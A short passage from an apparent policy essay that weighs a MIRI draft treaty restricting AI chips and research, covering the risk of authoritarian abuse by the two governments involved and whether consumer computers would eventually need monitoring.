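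An agreement would also give a few officials great power. Under the MIRI draft, two governments would decide who may own large numbers of AI chips, which research is legal and when a country has broken the rules. Nearly four-fifths of the world's people live outside those two countries. Officials could also use these powers to spy on rivals or punish inconvenient scientists. Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but argue that without it, one to ten people might control superintelligence. That comparison is persuasive only if someone would otherwise build superintelligence soon and be able to control it.

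The proposed limits would pose little threat to ordinary computer owners at first. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* points out that an H100 costs about $40,000, and that the largest successful training run across scattered computers has reached only about 0.1% of a frontier model's scale. This protection weakens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues concede that without a halt to research, consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them might be impossible and would be wrong anyway. If the research ban failed, governments would have to choose between monitoring personal computers and giving up the limits.
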